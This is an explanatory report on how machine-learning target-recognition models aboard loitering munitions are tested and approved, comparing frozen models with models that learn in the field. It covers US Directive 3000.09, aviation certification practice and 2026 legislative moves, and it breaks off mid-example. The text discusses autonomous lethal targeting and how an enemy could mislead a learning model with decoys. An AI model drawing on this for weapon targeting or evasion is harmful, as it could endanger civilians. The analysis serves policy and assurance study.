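# Frozen onboard models versus models that adapt in the field: how weapons are assured before deployment

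## Frozen models, learning models and weapons that cannot be reached after launch

An onboard model is a machine-learning model that runs on a computer inside a weapon. It is usually used to recognize objects in camera images, giving each object a label such as "tank" or "truck", a position in the image and a score for how well the image fits the label. Because the computing happens on board, the weapon still works when an enemy jams its radio. But the engineers who built the model cannot monitor, patch or recall it after launch, so a commander's confidence in it must rest on testing and approval beforehand. There is no agreement on how to test and approve these models, or on whether a model should ever change after approval.

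Suppose an army buys a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then strikes, and that it uses an onboard camera model to identify its targets, armoured vehicles. Similar drones already fly. Scaleout, a Swedish software company, has described tests at Karlskoga in Sweden in which a drone ran image-recognition models on a small Nvidia computer, over snow and at −18 °C. Its target types included missile launchers and command vehicles, and every step from first detection to intercept ran on board. Because the account comes from the maker, it is better evidence that such a system can fly than that it identifies targets correctly.

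### What training changes and what freezing fixes

The munition's recognition rule is learned rather than written by hand. The US Department of Defense (DoD) *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how developers set up a process that derives such a rule from a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs. The rule is spread over the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its formula. An image-recognition model can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning to an engineer.

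Training is the stage at which those numbers move. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes the loop in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The learning algorithm runs labelled examples through the model, a cost function measures the gap between the model's output and the correct label, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model more accurate. In the commonest method a single step is

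θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the cost, ∇L for the way the cost changes as each parameter changes, and η for a small step size. Developers repeat the step many thousands of times. In flight there is normally nothing like it. The computer combines the pixels of each new image with the stored parameters and produces a label, and since nobody supplies the correct answer, there is no cost to reduce.

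A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters do not change while it is in use. Regulators also call such a model "locked" or "static". Its outputs still vary because every image is different, but the rule that turns images into labels stays the same. Online learning changes the parameters during use, based on data that the system gathers in the field. Offline retraining means training a new version away from the field, then testing it and installing it as a replacement.

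"Online" learning here means learning during operation, which a munition could in principle do in radio silence, without the internet. To avoid confusion with the internet sense of "online", the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used other terms in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It distinguished "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) has applied the same terms to US military procurement.

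Frozen systems do update some things in flight, and it is easy to mistake this for learning. Once the munition has found a vehicle, its software keeps a track, a running estimate of where the vehicle is. A filter corrects the estimate with each new image:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

If the filter predicts that the vehicle is 100 metres along a road, the camera measures it at 110 metres, and the gain K is 0.4, the new estimate is 104 metres. The estimate changes many times a second, but the formula is the one that engineers tested, and the updates do not affect what the model counts as an armoured vehicle. Online learning would change what the model counts as one, so every earlier test score would have come from a different version of the model.

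### Four designs

Onboard models differ in how much they can change after testing. The simplest design uses a frozen model, which the manufacturer loads once and which stays unchanged until the weapon is used in a strike or scrapped.

A model can also be frozen during a mission but replaced between missions. Ukrainian practice tends toward this approach, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that they fit on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly as the battlefield changes. Such a model can still be frozen in flight, but it may be a newer version that nobody has had time to test.

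Other designs let a model adapt within fixed bounds. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes such an architecture for machines such as a four-legged robot in a mine shaft or a drone over a disaster site. The base model stays frozen. When the machine succeeds at a case slightly outside its experience, it stores that case in a separate layer without a person labelling it. These additions can extend only families of skills that the machine already has. A munition built like this might store a new view of a familiar tank but could not add ambulances to its target list. However, the design suits one-way munitions poorly, because the machine stores a case only after verifying a success, and a one-way munition is destroyed at the moment of its one decisive success.

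A model that learns freely has no preset limit on how it changes, and any data from the field may alter any parameter. The FAA sees this as a problem in principle. New versions arise during use, so nobody can qualify each one, and the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats such systems as a matter for research.

Product announcements often blur these categories. Under the headline *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*, Defence Blog reported a partnership between Scaleout and the French firm AI Verse that combines synthetic images with federated learning, in which separate sites train on their own data and share the resulting changes to the model instead of the raw footage. This is replacement between missions if engineers gather those changes, test the combined model and then install it, but online learning if each device applies its own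 changes as it flies. The difference is whether anyone tests the new parameters before a weapon acts on them.

### How a weapon passes out of reach

Jamming is the best-documented reason that weapons cannot be reached after launch. Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describes Ukraine as "a web of constant jamming, counter-jamming, frequency-hopping, and disrupted connections". According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, which removes the need for a steady link and a skilled pilot, raises the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Armies will accept some loss of control for a gain that large.

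How much they lose varies a great deal. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reports that people still fly Ukraine's drones by hand, and that neural networks recognise objects and steer only the last stretch. CSIS puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about 1 kilometre, which a drone at 100 km/h covers in 36 seconds. Weapons like the US Disruptor, a loitering munition, are at the other extreme. Airforce Technology, in *Disruptor Loitering Munition, US*, gives its endurance as more than 14 hours and its range as up to 1,400 kilometres. If its operators kept radio silence for the whole flight, the model could run for more than 14 hours without contact.

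A commander may cut a working radio link because transmissions can reveal the position of the weapon or its crew. A one-way munition brings back no recordings, so the evidence of its mistakes is destroyed with it. Munitions can also sit in depots for years while the vehicles they are meant to recognise change. Engineers can still update stored munitions, though not those in flight, provided that someone opens the container, connects a cable and has a tested new version to load.

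DoD (2024), in its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test organisations to support controls over systems already in the field, among them automatic alerts, disengagement and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. Most such controls presuppose that somebody can reach the system. For a munition out of contact, four of them go:

- monitoring, because nobody receives the model's labels and scores or notices that they have gone wrong;
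- patching, because nobody can send a correction, even for a fault that engineers already understand;
- recall, because nobody can order the weapon home or call off its attack;
- rollback, because nobody can command a return to the version that worked last month.

Automatic safeguards can still work after launch, when people can no longer reach the weapon. Builders may install runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor that overrides a complex component when it is about to leave safe limits. The monitor could break off an attack if the munition strays outside its assigned area, but people have to choose those limits in advance too. People can also still control the munitions that have not been launched. If observers see one munition dive at a tractor, the army can ground the rest.

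### From training data to strike

The example munition passes through eight stages, and the chances to correct its model run out well before the last.

1. Developers collect and label images. Defence Blog speaks of thousands of examples across different lighting, weather, angles and sensor types, and notes that footage from active operations is often too sensitive to move. Correction is cheap at this point: someone who spots mislabelled trucks can relabel them.

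2. Developers train the model. DoD's manual separates the training data from a validation set, which developers use to tune the learning process, and from a test set, which measures the finished model. Testers also hold an independent test set that the developers never receive. If the scores are poor, the developers change the data or the settings and train again.

3. Engineers fit the model to the munition's chip. An interviewee in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity* gave the principle as using the smallest practical footprint, since power and bandwidth are both scarce. Compressing a model can alter its behaviour, so DoD wants evaluators to consider the effects. Engineers can still compare the two versions and redo the conversion.

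4. Testers try the whole munition. Test and evaluation means trials that measure how a system performs, first for its developers and then under realistic conditions of use. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the developers' trials and includes adversarial testing among its methods. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the operational test office, oversees realistic testing of major weapons. Failures here send the model back to training.

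5. Officials approve the weapon, or refuse. They may restrict it to an operational design domain, the written set of conditions for which people have designed, tested and approved it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to carry out a weapon review, a legal check of whether they may lawfully use a new weapon, and in the United States DoD Directive 3000.09 sets further conditions for autonomous weapons.

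6. The munition goes into storage. Engineers can install a retrained model, and should then do regression testing: rerunning earlier tests to show that nothing that worked has broken. This is the last point at which anyone can change the model itself.

7. A crew plans the mission. It can no longer repair the model's errors, but it can limit where they matter. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reported on Swedish attack drones that pick and bomb targets with no human input and no external communications. A day later Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, added that the drone had relied on a map drawn by a person. The two descriptions agree if "no human input" refers to the flight alone. For the example munition, a map that leaves out a village may do more for the villagers than another point of accuracy.

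8. The crew launches. While a link holds, an operator may be able to abort. Once it fails, the munition searches, identifies and strikes with the parameters it left with. If the model has taken a bus for a troop carrier, the result is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

Two further terms belong to the testing stage. Verification checks that a system meets its specification; validation checks that the specification fits the intended use. Suppose the contract demands that the model find 90 percent of armoured vehicles in daylight images. Verification asks whether it does. Validation asks whether daylight images are the right demand for an army that will fight in winter, when much of the day is dusk. (The "validation set" of stage 2 is an unrelated use of the word.)

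### When the field differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. DoD's guidebook uses a related term, "representativeness", for the extent to which the development data match the intended mission environment in their features, labels and the correlations between them.

Suppose a munition's frozen model correctly labels 95 percent of summer images and 60 percent of snow images, and nine in ten test images show summer. Its overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. If the army then uses the munition in January snow, accuracy drops to 60 percent. The model has not changed and the score was calculated correctly, but it applied to a mix of images that the munition no longer receives.

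Unlike snow, an enemy deliberately tries to defeat the weapon. A countermeasure is anything an adversary does to make a weapon miss, misidentify or ignore its target, such as using netting or decoys, or welding a cage over a turret. CSIS found that recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data to stay accurate as evasion tactics improve. A model frozen before the weapon leaves the depot gets no such updates and may lose accuracy, but if the model keeps changing after that, its test results no longer describe it.

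One approach is to freeze the model, certify it for stated conditions and use it only in those conditions. Another is to let it keep learning in the field, since an enemy who changes his vehicles every few weeks will defeat a model that cannot adapt. Some would forbid any learning after deployment, because a weapon that has changed its own targeting rule is no longer the one that people tested and approved. Others would keep every version frozen in flight but retest and replace it often, which shifts the work to test ranges and depots.

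## What US policy requires before an autonomous weapon is fielded

In the United States, DoD Directive 3000.09 covers weapons like the example munition. The Department of Defense first issued it in November 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy, so the department can waive parts of it or rewrite it without going to Congress. It does not mention or ban online learning, but several of its conditions make sense only if someone can observe and change a weapon after fielding, which is difficult with a munition that flies out of contact.

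### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, had "a human operator" instead of "an operator" but was otherwise the same. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, so a munition designed to fly without a link to its operators cannot qualify.

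A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track, identify and rank potential targets and time the shot, as long as a person chooses the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but tanks in general or a given model of tank do not.

So the category depends on what the operator has chosen, regardless of how the recognition software works. Suppose the crew sends the example munition to a valley to attack any armoured vehicle there. The crew has chosen a class of target, so the munition is autonomous. If the crew instead sends it after a specific column that a reconnaissance drone has just filmed at a bridge, it is semi-autonomous. The camera, model and parameters are the same in both cases, and the model can misclassify a bus as a troop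 carrier in either.

This is why many fire-and-forget munitions count as semi-autonomous, including those that lock on to a target only after launch. A homing sensor's "acquisition basket" is the area in which it can pick up a target when it switches on. The crew's tactics must make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the basket are ones an operator selected. A person therefore chooses the target through aim and timing, and the weapon doesn't need to tell a chosen tank from any other.

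That works well for a missile fired at tanks a few kilometres away across open ground, but less well for a slow munition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the drones arrive. At 30 km/h, a tank could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. The directive does not settle how tightly bounded a target group must be, so it is unclear whether the swarm may search that area for individual tanks.

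The two definitions also differ in that capability makes a weapon autonomous, while the department's intended use makes it semi-autonomous. Just Security points out that militaries field some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous, with only doctrine and policy limiting them. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the operator makes the final decision to engage. Any weapon that the department intends to have an autonomous mode needs senior review. Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without that approval, though a setting and an order may be all that prevents it.

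### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Major programmes enter formal development at "Milestone B", the decision to begin full engineering work, and others enter it after the preliminary design review. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, so a prototype needs this approval if it is sent to war but not if it is on a test range.

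| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or else ends them or returns to the operator | No separate item, though the general policy still applies |
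| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Later correction | No separate item | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

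The directive's definition of "failure" covers jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors, so a frozen model that mistakes a new decoy for a target has failed even if it runs exactly as its engineers built it. Minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. The directive sets no number for an acceptable level, so the reviewers have to judge it case by case.

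Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior reviews. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, provided that the department does not intend them to have an autonomous mode. The second is operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, to defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack. The third is operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The semi-autonomous exemption is the most important for munitions that fly out of reach.

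When there is an urgent military need, any reviewing official may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the two reviews. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules in Section 3.

The directive does not cover mines, even though a mine can sit for years where nobody can monitor or update it. It gives no reason for the exclusion and does not define a mine. If a maker put the example munition's camera model into a roadside device that waited for a tank, classifying the device as a mine would exempt it from both the reviews and Section 3, though the law and policy on mines would still apply.

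Outsiders cannot easily check how strictly reviewers apply these requirements. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been or would be reviewed. Official descriptions can also mislead. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which the directive does not require.

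### The testing rules in Section 3

Section 3 applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. Even a fire-and-forget munition exempt from senior review must go through verification and validation, developers' trials and realistic operational tests. The tests must show that it works as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries". Success on a fixed set of pictures of camouflaged tanks is weak evidence of that, because an adaptive adversary will look for whatever the pictures left out. Testers therefore need people who play the enemy and keep trying new ways to fool the finished model.

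Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when parts interact. Suppose that, for a single frame, the example munition's model scores a tractor under a tarpaulin just above the threshold for an armoured vehicle. That error would do no harm by itself, but if the tracking software keeps hold of any target it acquires, the munition may follow the tractor into a village. The model and the tracking software each meet their specifications, so only a trial of the whole munition is likely to reveal the problem.

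For weapons that use AI, tests must confirm that the autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement concerns engineers' ability to change the software, and the directive also requires testing of the changes they make. Advocates of adaptation in the field could still cite the requirement, with some justification, as official support for frequent updates.

Once initial operational testing is over, the operational test office directs the collection of data from the system, and any further changes must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. The testers should use automated tools, including simulation, wherever feasible. They must also look for new "operating states". The directive pairs these with a "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which. The example munition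 might have four states, with 1 marking a transition that its software allows:

| From / to | Transit | Search | Attack | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Search | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose engineers let the munition resume its search after losing a target. The entry from attack to search changes from 0 to 1, and the weapon can make several attempts instead of one. This change may require new operational tests of the whole system. A new state, such as landing to wait for a target, would need its own tests.

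This scheme suits conventional software better than a trained model. If engineers retrain the model to recognise a new troop carrier, the munition's four states and all sixteen entries stay the same, but it may now pass from search to attack when it detects a farm truck. Only the general rule on further changes would cover that change in behaviour.

The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which could be read more broadly to include a model's parameters, since they form a vector. On that reading, every training step creates a new operating state, and the test office could require tests for each one. The narrow reading is closer to what engineers usually mean by a state, but anyone who wants to stop a model from learning in the field could invoke the broad one.

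### Monitoring and correcting a weapon out of reach

Paragraph 4.1.d lists the conditions for fielding, two of which matter most here. Officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. They must also verify that tests have shown that the weapon can be reprogrammed fast enough for "timely correction" of any unintended behaviour found in later operations.

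Neither duty has much practical effect for a munition in flight without a communications link. The lack of a link also limits how other rules can be met. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its intended time and area must either end the engagement or get more input from its operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, include the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. Without a link, an automatic onboard monitor would have to do this.

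Such munitions can probably meet paragraph 4.1.d, although a strict reader might conclude that none can. The paragraph refers to "the system", which in procurement usually means a type of weapon with its software, stocks and support, and the directive expressly covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. If the duties apply to the fleet, an army can take steps to meet them. Staff can take sample munitions out of the depot and run the model on fresh images of enemy vehicles, and a second drone can film some of the strikes. When the results get worse, engineers can retrain the model, test it and load it onto the stored munitions.

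The time to correct a fault depends mostly on steps other than programming. Suppose an army takes 5 days to notice that its munitions are diving at tractors, 7 days to collect and label images, 2 days to retrain the model and 10 days to test it. The first corrected munition is ready after 24 days. At 30 launches a day, 720 munitions will have flown with the fault by then, unless commanders stop or restrict the launches. If crews can install the corrected model on 200 munitions a day, updating a stock of 4,000 takes another 20 days. A demonstration that covered only the retraining would report 2 days. The directive sets no deadline and no rule for when to start counting, so two programmes could report very different things under the same heading.

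The officials who verify these conditions do not review semi-autonomous munitions. Section 3 provides a weaker substitute. It includes the test of rapid reprogramming, and it requires the service that owns the weapon to arrange monitoring for changes in the design or operational environment that call for more tests. The Deputy Secretary can waive the part of the directive that contains paragraph 4.1.d, so an autonomous munition rushed to the front could skip that paragraph's stricter conditions but would still have to meet those of Section 3.

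### Applying the rules to a model that changes itself

If the maker adds online learning to the example munition, each adjustment of the parameters may count as a "further change" that testers must examine. If so, the munition cannot comply while out of contact. The text does not expressly require the test before a changed version is first used, but the stated purpose is to ensure that critical safety features still work, and a test after the strike comes too late for that. On this reading, the directive effectively bans online learning in one-way munitions, although it was not written as a ban.

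The maker could reply that learning is part of the approved design, because the learning algorithm stays the same and only the parameters change, much as a track estimate changes in a frozen system. The rule on further changes would then not apply, and the tests before fielding would alone have to show that the munition works as anticipated with every model it might learn. An enemy who knows that the munition learns can try to influence which model it ends up with, for example by putting misleading objects in front of it. Testers probably could not show that the munition works in all these cases without some limit on how far the parameters can change.

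An approved weapon that is later modified needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, target sets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval. Each new version is compared with the one the officials approved, so small changes add up. Suppose each update in the field changes the model's label on 0.1 percent of a fixed set of test images. After 200 updates, the model could disagree with the approved version on as many as 20 percent of them, which is probably a substantial difference even though no single update looks like one. The directive sets no threshold, though, and nobody is there to make the comparison in flight. The new reviews must also take place before formal development and again before fielding, but a version created by updates in the field is already in use.

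A frozen model still faces part of this difficulty. If the enemy adopts new countermeasures but the munition is unchanged, it does not count as a modified version, so the old senior approval appears to stand. Only the duties to monitor and retest cover the new countermeasures. Those duties can be met in the depot, where engineers can build a replacement model, testers can examine it, and officials can compare it with the approved version before the munition is launched. Of the designs in the previous section, a model that stays frozen in flight but is replaced between missions fits the 2023 text most easily.

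### The rewrite that the White House ordered

Breaking Defense found that the 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account, also described the core as unchanged.

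A larger revision may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) until September 3 to issue an updated directive, with a review every year afterwards. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to test AI systems rigorously. A separate rule would bar vendors from materially modifying systems without the government's knowledge and approval.

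Some of its definitions could matter a good deal for onboard models. Reliability means performing without failure "under given conditions", which a frozen model certified for stated conditions could achieve. Robustness extends to circumstances "outside intended operating conditions", which that certification does not cover. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Read literally, this definition means that a munition out of contact is not controllable. If the drafters carry these terms into the new directive, they will have to decide whether controllability applies to each munition or to the fleet.

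A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried rewrite would compress testing or weaken human judgment. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and how the department would balance speed against the risk of enemy manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked whether adversaries might exploit incidents to make the United States lose its foreign bases, what protected civilians in host countries, whether allies had been briefed, and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm. The question about manipulation is the most relevant to a learning model, because an enemy can also manipulate such a model through the data it learns from. None of the six questions deals with retesting after a change.

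Gallego asked for answers by June 26 and had not received any when NOTUS reported on the letter that month. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the drafters had made the current text adaptable to new technology and that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. His point about incentives is reasonable, since soldiers do not want weapons that fail, but it is weaker for faults that crews never see.

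Congress has been working on its own rules through the annual defense policy bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), this version would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for verification and testing. The operational test office, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, would have to ensure that the weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help engineers correct later versions if crews can observe the incidents.

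Other parts of the Senate text look difficult for one-way munitions to meet. By Liang's account, systems would have to allow human supervision, include means of intervention or termination, send adequate monitoring data to their controllers and keep records of how they selected targets. A munition under radio silence sends no data, and its records are destroyed with it. Unless the final wording accommodates such weapons, the bill could restrict them more tightly than the directive does. Responsibility for testing is also unclear. According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill tracker's summary, the head of a proposed robotics command would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The same commander would then be responsible for both building up these forces and testing their weapons.

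The House approach leaves more to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its subcommittee text of May 2026, would give the department a year from enactment to revise the directive. The revision would have to include "criteria and procedures for rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes" to software, models, data or operational context. This comes closer to a rule for retrained models than anything in the 2023 directive, because it explicitly covers changes to models and data. But it is written for changes made before fielding, and a model that learns online changes after it is fielded. The text would also require timelines for re-evaluating approved systems, and twice-yearly reports to Congress through 2032 on which systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended.

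As of December 5, 2026, three months after the White House deadline, there was no public sign of a revised directive, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. No final defense bill combining the House and Senate texts appears to have been public by then either. The Pentagon is meanwhile building a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A November 30 memo, obtained by Vincent (2026) and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets October 1, 2027 as the target for the command's first operational capability. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation they want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

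## The case for freezing a model and certifying it for stated conditions

Freezing a model and certifying it for stated conditions means settling everything before launch. Civil aviation has done the most to turn this idea into a method. EASA's guidance on machine learning applies only to models frozen by the time of approval.

### What a fixed model makes possible

Suppose testers fly 200 of the example munitions against real and dummy vehicles, and the army then buys 4,000 more. The 200 trials are evidence about every munition in the depot if they all carry the same parameters, but only about the starting version if each munition learns as it flies.

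A fixed model also makes errors easier to investigate. If a munition misidentifies a tractor as a target and the impact destroys its recordings, engineers still have an exact copy of the model. They can film similar tractors from similar angles until they find views that produce the wrong label, then measure how common the error is, retrain the model and test the new version on the same images. If the munition had been learning in flight, the impact would also have destroyed the parameters it used in the attack. Engineers who could not reproduce the error would not know whether their images or their copy of the model differed from the munition's.

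Munitions carrying the same frozen model can still behave differently. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a working group that drafts European standards for AI in aircraft, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". In an image model, most of the randomness comes from training, where the starting values and the order of the examples affect the result. Once frozen, the model should give the same label for the same pixels on the same chip, apart from small rounding differences. But no two cameras produce exactly the same pixels, so one munition may classify a vehicle as a target while another does not if the vehicle's score is close to the threshold. Trials should therefore use munitions from the production line, with ordinary cameras and some wear.

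Munitions with identical parameters also have identical flaws. If one misclassifies a certain farm trailer, all 4,000 probably will, and an enemy who captures one can experiment on it at leisure. Advocates of freezing can reply that engineers need to find a shared flaw only once and the army can then ground the rest, but this helps only where observers see the strikes.

Freezing the model gives the commander test figures that still apply on the day. Testers might report that by day, in clear weather and over open ground, the munition found 93 of 100 armoured vehicles and dived at 1 of 200 tractors. A commander who knows that farmers are bringing in the harvest can then decide whether that is good enough. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* lists testability as a separate property, meaning roughly how effectively and efficiently testers can set criteria for a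 system. A frozen model has an advantage here because the criteria and the results apply to the same unchanged model.

### Operational design domains on roads and in the air

All of this depends on the list of conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from driving automation, where SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of automated driving, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving feature is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather. ISO 34503 provides a common vocabulary for describing these domains, covering the road and its surroundings, weather and light, and other traffic.

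Aircraft makers have also long recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers the existing practice too informal for machine learning. It wants one description of the operational domain, which covers the whole system, and another of the ODD, which covers the component that contains the model. The ODD is more detailed because developers use it to choose training data and to monitor data in service. For the munition, the operational domain would include "usable in winter", while the ODD would include "snow on the hull, sun below 15 degrees, target 40 to 120 pixels wide". Ranges can depend on one another, so the permitted search height might fall as visibility gets worse.

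In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) gave what they call a first rigorous characterisation of operational design domains (ODDs) for aviation. They start from data, and contrast this with road practice, which builds domains from scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Starting from data probably suits weapons better, because a maker can measure light and range but could hardly list every scene an enemy might stage.

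The aviation standard for this work, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing it jointly. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on December 31, 2026. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), the draft promotes a W-shaped process. Developers design and validate the model in the first V, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware in the second. For the munition, this would mean verifying the compressed model on its small onboard chip, however well the original performed in the laboratory.

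EASA is further along, though it has no final rules either. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, as EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. In June 2026 EASA (2026) put a third issue of its guidance out for comment until August 12. This draft extends to "advanced automation", including operations with no human end user present, a category that would include an autonomous munition if it were a civil aircraft. The second issue, from 2024, covers only systems under human oversight. In it, EASA also said it would initially accept no machine-learning components at the two highest levels of development assurance, which apply to the most safety-critical functions. Armies can therefore borrow aviation's methods, but aviation has no precedent for certifying a model that picks targets alone.

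### Writing a domain and finding the gaps

EASA requires test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) but leaves developers to work out how to show that it does. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues worked through an example at the German Aerospace Center, using a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

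They began with five variables: the height difference between the aircraft, each one's vertical speed, the time until they are closest and the previous advice to the pilot. They cut each variable into bins, and the full set of combinations came to

100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

They then kept the other aircraft in level flight and left out the previous advice, which cut the total to 192,000. Next they removed combinations that could not lead to a near collision. If a near collision means a height difference under 100 feet, and the aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 feet a minute, the largest difference that still matters with τ seconds to go is

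h_max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet

With 10 seconds left, that is 633 feet, so nobody needs to test a gap of 1,000 feet at that point. Removing such cases, along with encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, left 76,416 combinations. A file of 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62 percent.

A very large dataset can leave most of a domain empty because the data cluster in the same places. Most of the reduction came from narrowing the question, and a result for level intruders does not carry over to climbing ones. The last exclusion is debatable, since bad advice could turn two aircraft that are moving apart back toward each other.

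The same procedure works for the munition. Its developers might choose these variables:

| Variable | Levels | Does the crew know it before launch? | Can the munition check it in flight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | Winter, spring, summer, autumn | Yes | Yes, from the date |
| Light | Day, twilight, night | Yes | Yes, from the camera's exposure |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snowfall | Mostly, from forecasts | Partly, from image contrast |
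| Background | Open ground, woodland, built-up area | Partly, from maps | Partly, from its position and a stored map |
| Concealment | Five degrees, from fully exposed to almost hidden | No | Poorly |

Five conditions with 4, 3, 4, 3 and 5 possible values make 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 720 combinations. If the army will fight only in lowlands, it can rule out snowfall in summer, which removes 45 combinations and leaves 675.

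Suppose the developers have images from three sources:

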